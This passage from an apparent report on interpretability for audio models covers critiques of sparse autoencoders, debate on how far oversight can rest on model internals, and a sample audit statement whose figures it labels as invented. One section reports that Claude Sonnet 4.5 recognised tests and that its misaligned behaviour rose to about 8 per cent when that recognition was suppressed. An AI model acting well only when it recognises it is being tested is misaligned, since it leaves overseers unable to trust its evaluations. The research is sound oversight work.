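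The features did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, but the team still gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at finding such flaws in data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising autoencoder-probe results that disappeared whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative method.

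Later work has questioned the usual measures of success for sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations created from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Each design explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the common ones.

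They then trained autoencoders on real language models, keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well people or software could interpret their features, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. For how precisely researchers could edit the model using the features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. The remaining parts could still learn, so the result does not show that every feature is meaningless, but a good score is weak evidence that the features are the model's own.

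Faisal and colleagues compared the features they named in Qwen2-Audio only with raw neurons. An autoencoder with partly random features would be a harder baseline to beat, and a vendor who relies on named audio features should report how its features compare with that baseline.

### How much oversight can rest on internals

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that developers would soon deploy extremely powerful systems without understanding them. He wanted interpretability to be able to detect most problems in models by 2027. He hoped for something like a brain scan, which could reveal faults in a model that do not show in its behaviour.

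Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied within weeks in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large models are too complex to reduce to a set of small mechanisms, and that years of effort had produced little of practical use. They preferred to study patterns spread across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking each molecule.

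By December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved some way towards the sceptics. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team calls progress towards complete explanations disappointing and names self-repair as one obstacle. It wants such work to continue as one bet among several, judged by results on concrete tasks. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for work that researchers can test on current models. Nanda had earlier told 80,000 Hours that confidence in a system should come from a portfolio of methods, and praised probes as simple and effective.

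Joshi and colleagues accept that a method can be useful without a full explanation, but they worry that success on a test task does not show where else the method will work. A probe that catches bad transcripts in one hospital may fail in another, and the hospitals need to know which assumptions must hold in both.

The audio evidence so far supports the modest position. Probes that detect bad transcripts and changes to Whisper's activations that reduce invented text have both shown measured benefits, and neither required a complete explanation of the model. But if written reasoning becomes less informative, as the AI Security Institute's findings suggest, Amodei's concern becomes more pressing, because overseers will depend more on activations, whether or not anyone can fully explain them.

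### A developer's use of internal evidence

Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic used evidence from the model's internals in 2025 before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests, so its good behaviour might not continue in normal use. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

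The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The experiment supports claim 4, that changing this part of the model changes its behaviour. Google DeepMind points out that the hard part is confirming that the model behaved differently because it no longer recognised the test. A matched random control would subtract random directions of the same size.

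Sonnet 4.5 does not take sound as input, so the audit provides no evidence about listening, but speech systems could have a similar problem. Many audio tests use synthetic voices, and a model might treat them differently from real callers. An auditor could play the same script in synthetic and human voices and compare the replies. The auditor could also use a probe to check whether the model's activations separate synthetic from human voices even when the recording quality is the same.

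### From open models to closed products

Most findings about audio internals come from open models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. Das, for example, used three models with 7 to 13 billion. Many deployed assistants are closed models whose developers do not publish their size or design.

The tasks differ too, because most of the experiments use multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token and the investigator knows which position to examine. In a phone conversation, the assistant may greet the caller, repeat the order and only then give a number. If it has already said "five boxes", those words become part of its input. A later "five" may then come from its own earlier reply, and an experiment limited to the first answer would not detect this.

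A closed product that behaves like an open model may still work differently inside, as the rival circuits found by Méloux and colleagues illustrate. Open models are more useful as a source of predictions to test on closed products, such as the effect of input order in Qwen2-Audio. If moving the case notes changes a closed assistant's replies in the same way, the delivery firm has learned how to arrange its prompt, but not which components cause the effect.

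Only someone with access to a closed model can test claims about its internals. An auditor could write the test calls, keep the right answers secret, and choose the random controls. The vendor would then run the experiments and return every result. The auditor would still have to trust that the vendor tested the deployed version, unless an independent party could check.

### An audit statement for the delivery assistant

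*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. An audit statement can do the same. The example below assumes that the delivery firm runs an open model, and its figures are invented. A firm with a closed model could complete only the parts about the model's replies.

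| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the case notes contradict the caller, the assistant often replies with the number in the notes, although its activations usually contain the caller's number. |
| Tests of replies | In 400 calls with false notes, the assistant gave the notes' number 240 times. Without the notes, it gave the caller's number in 388 of the same calls. |
| Test of activations | A probe identified the caller's number in 223 of the 240 failed calls. |
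| Intervention | Strengthening the caller's number in the activations corrected 108 of the 240 replies. |
| Controls | The probe's training calls had random numbers in the notes and came from other speakers. On silent calls it was right 13 per cent of the time, which is chance for eight numbers. None of 19 random directions of equal size corrected more than 12 replies. Strengthening a number that nobody had said produced that number in 101 of the 240 calls. |
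| Assumptions | The strengthened activations stay within the range seen in ordinary calls. The test callers speak like the firm's customers. |
| Scope | One model version and prompt; English; 40 speakers on phone lines; numbers from two to nine; notes placed before the call; the assistant's first reply only. The statement lapses when the model, prompt or audio software changes. |
| What remains unknown | The intervention shows that this part of the activations can set the reply. Because it worked almost as well for a number nobody had said, it does not show that the caller's number had any influence in the original calls. The tests do not establish how the notes prevailed, whether one mechanism explains all 240 failures, or how often real callers are right when they contradict the notes. |
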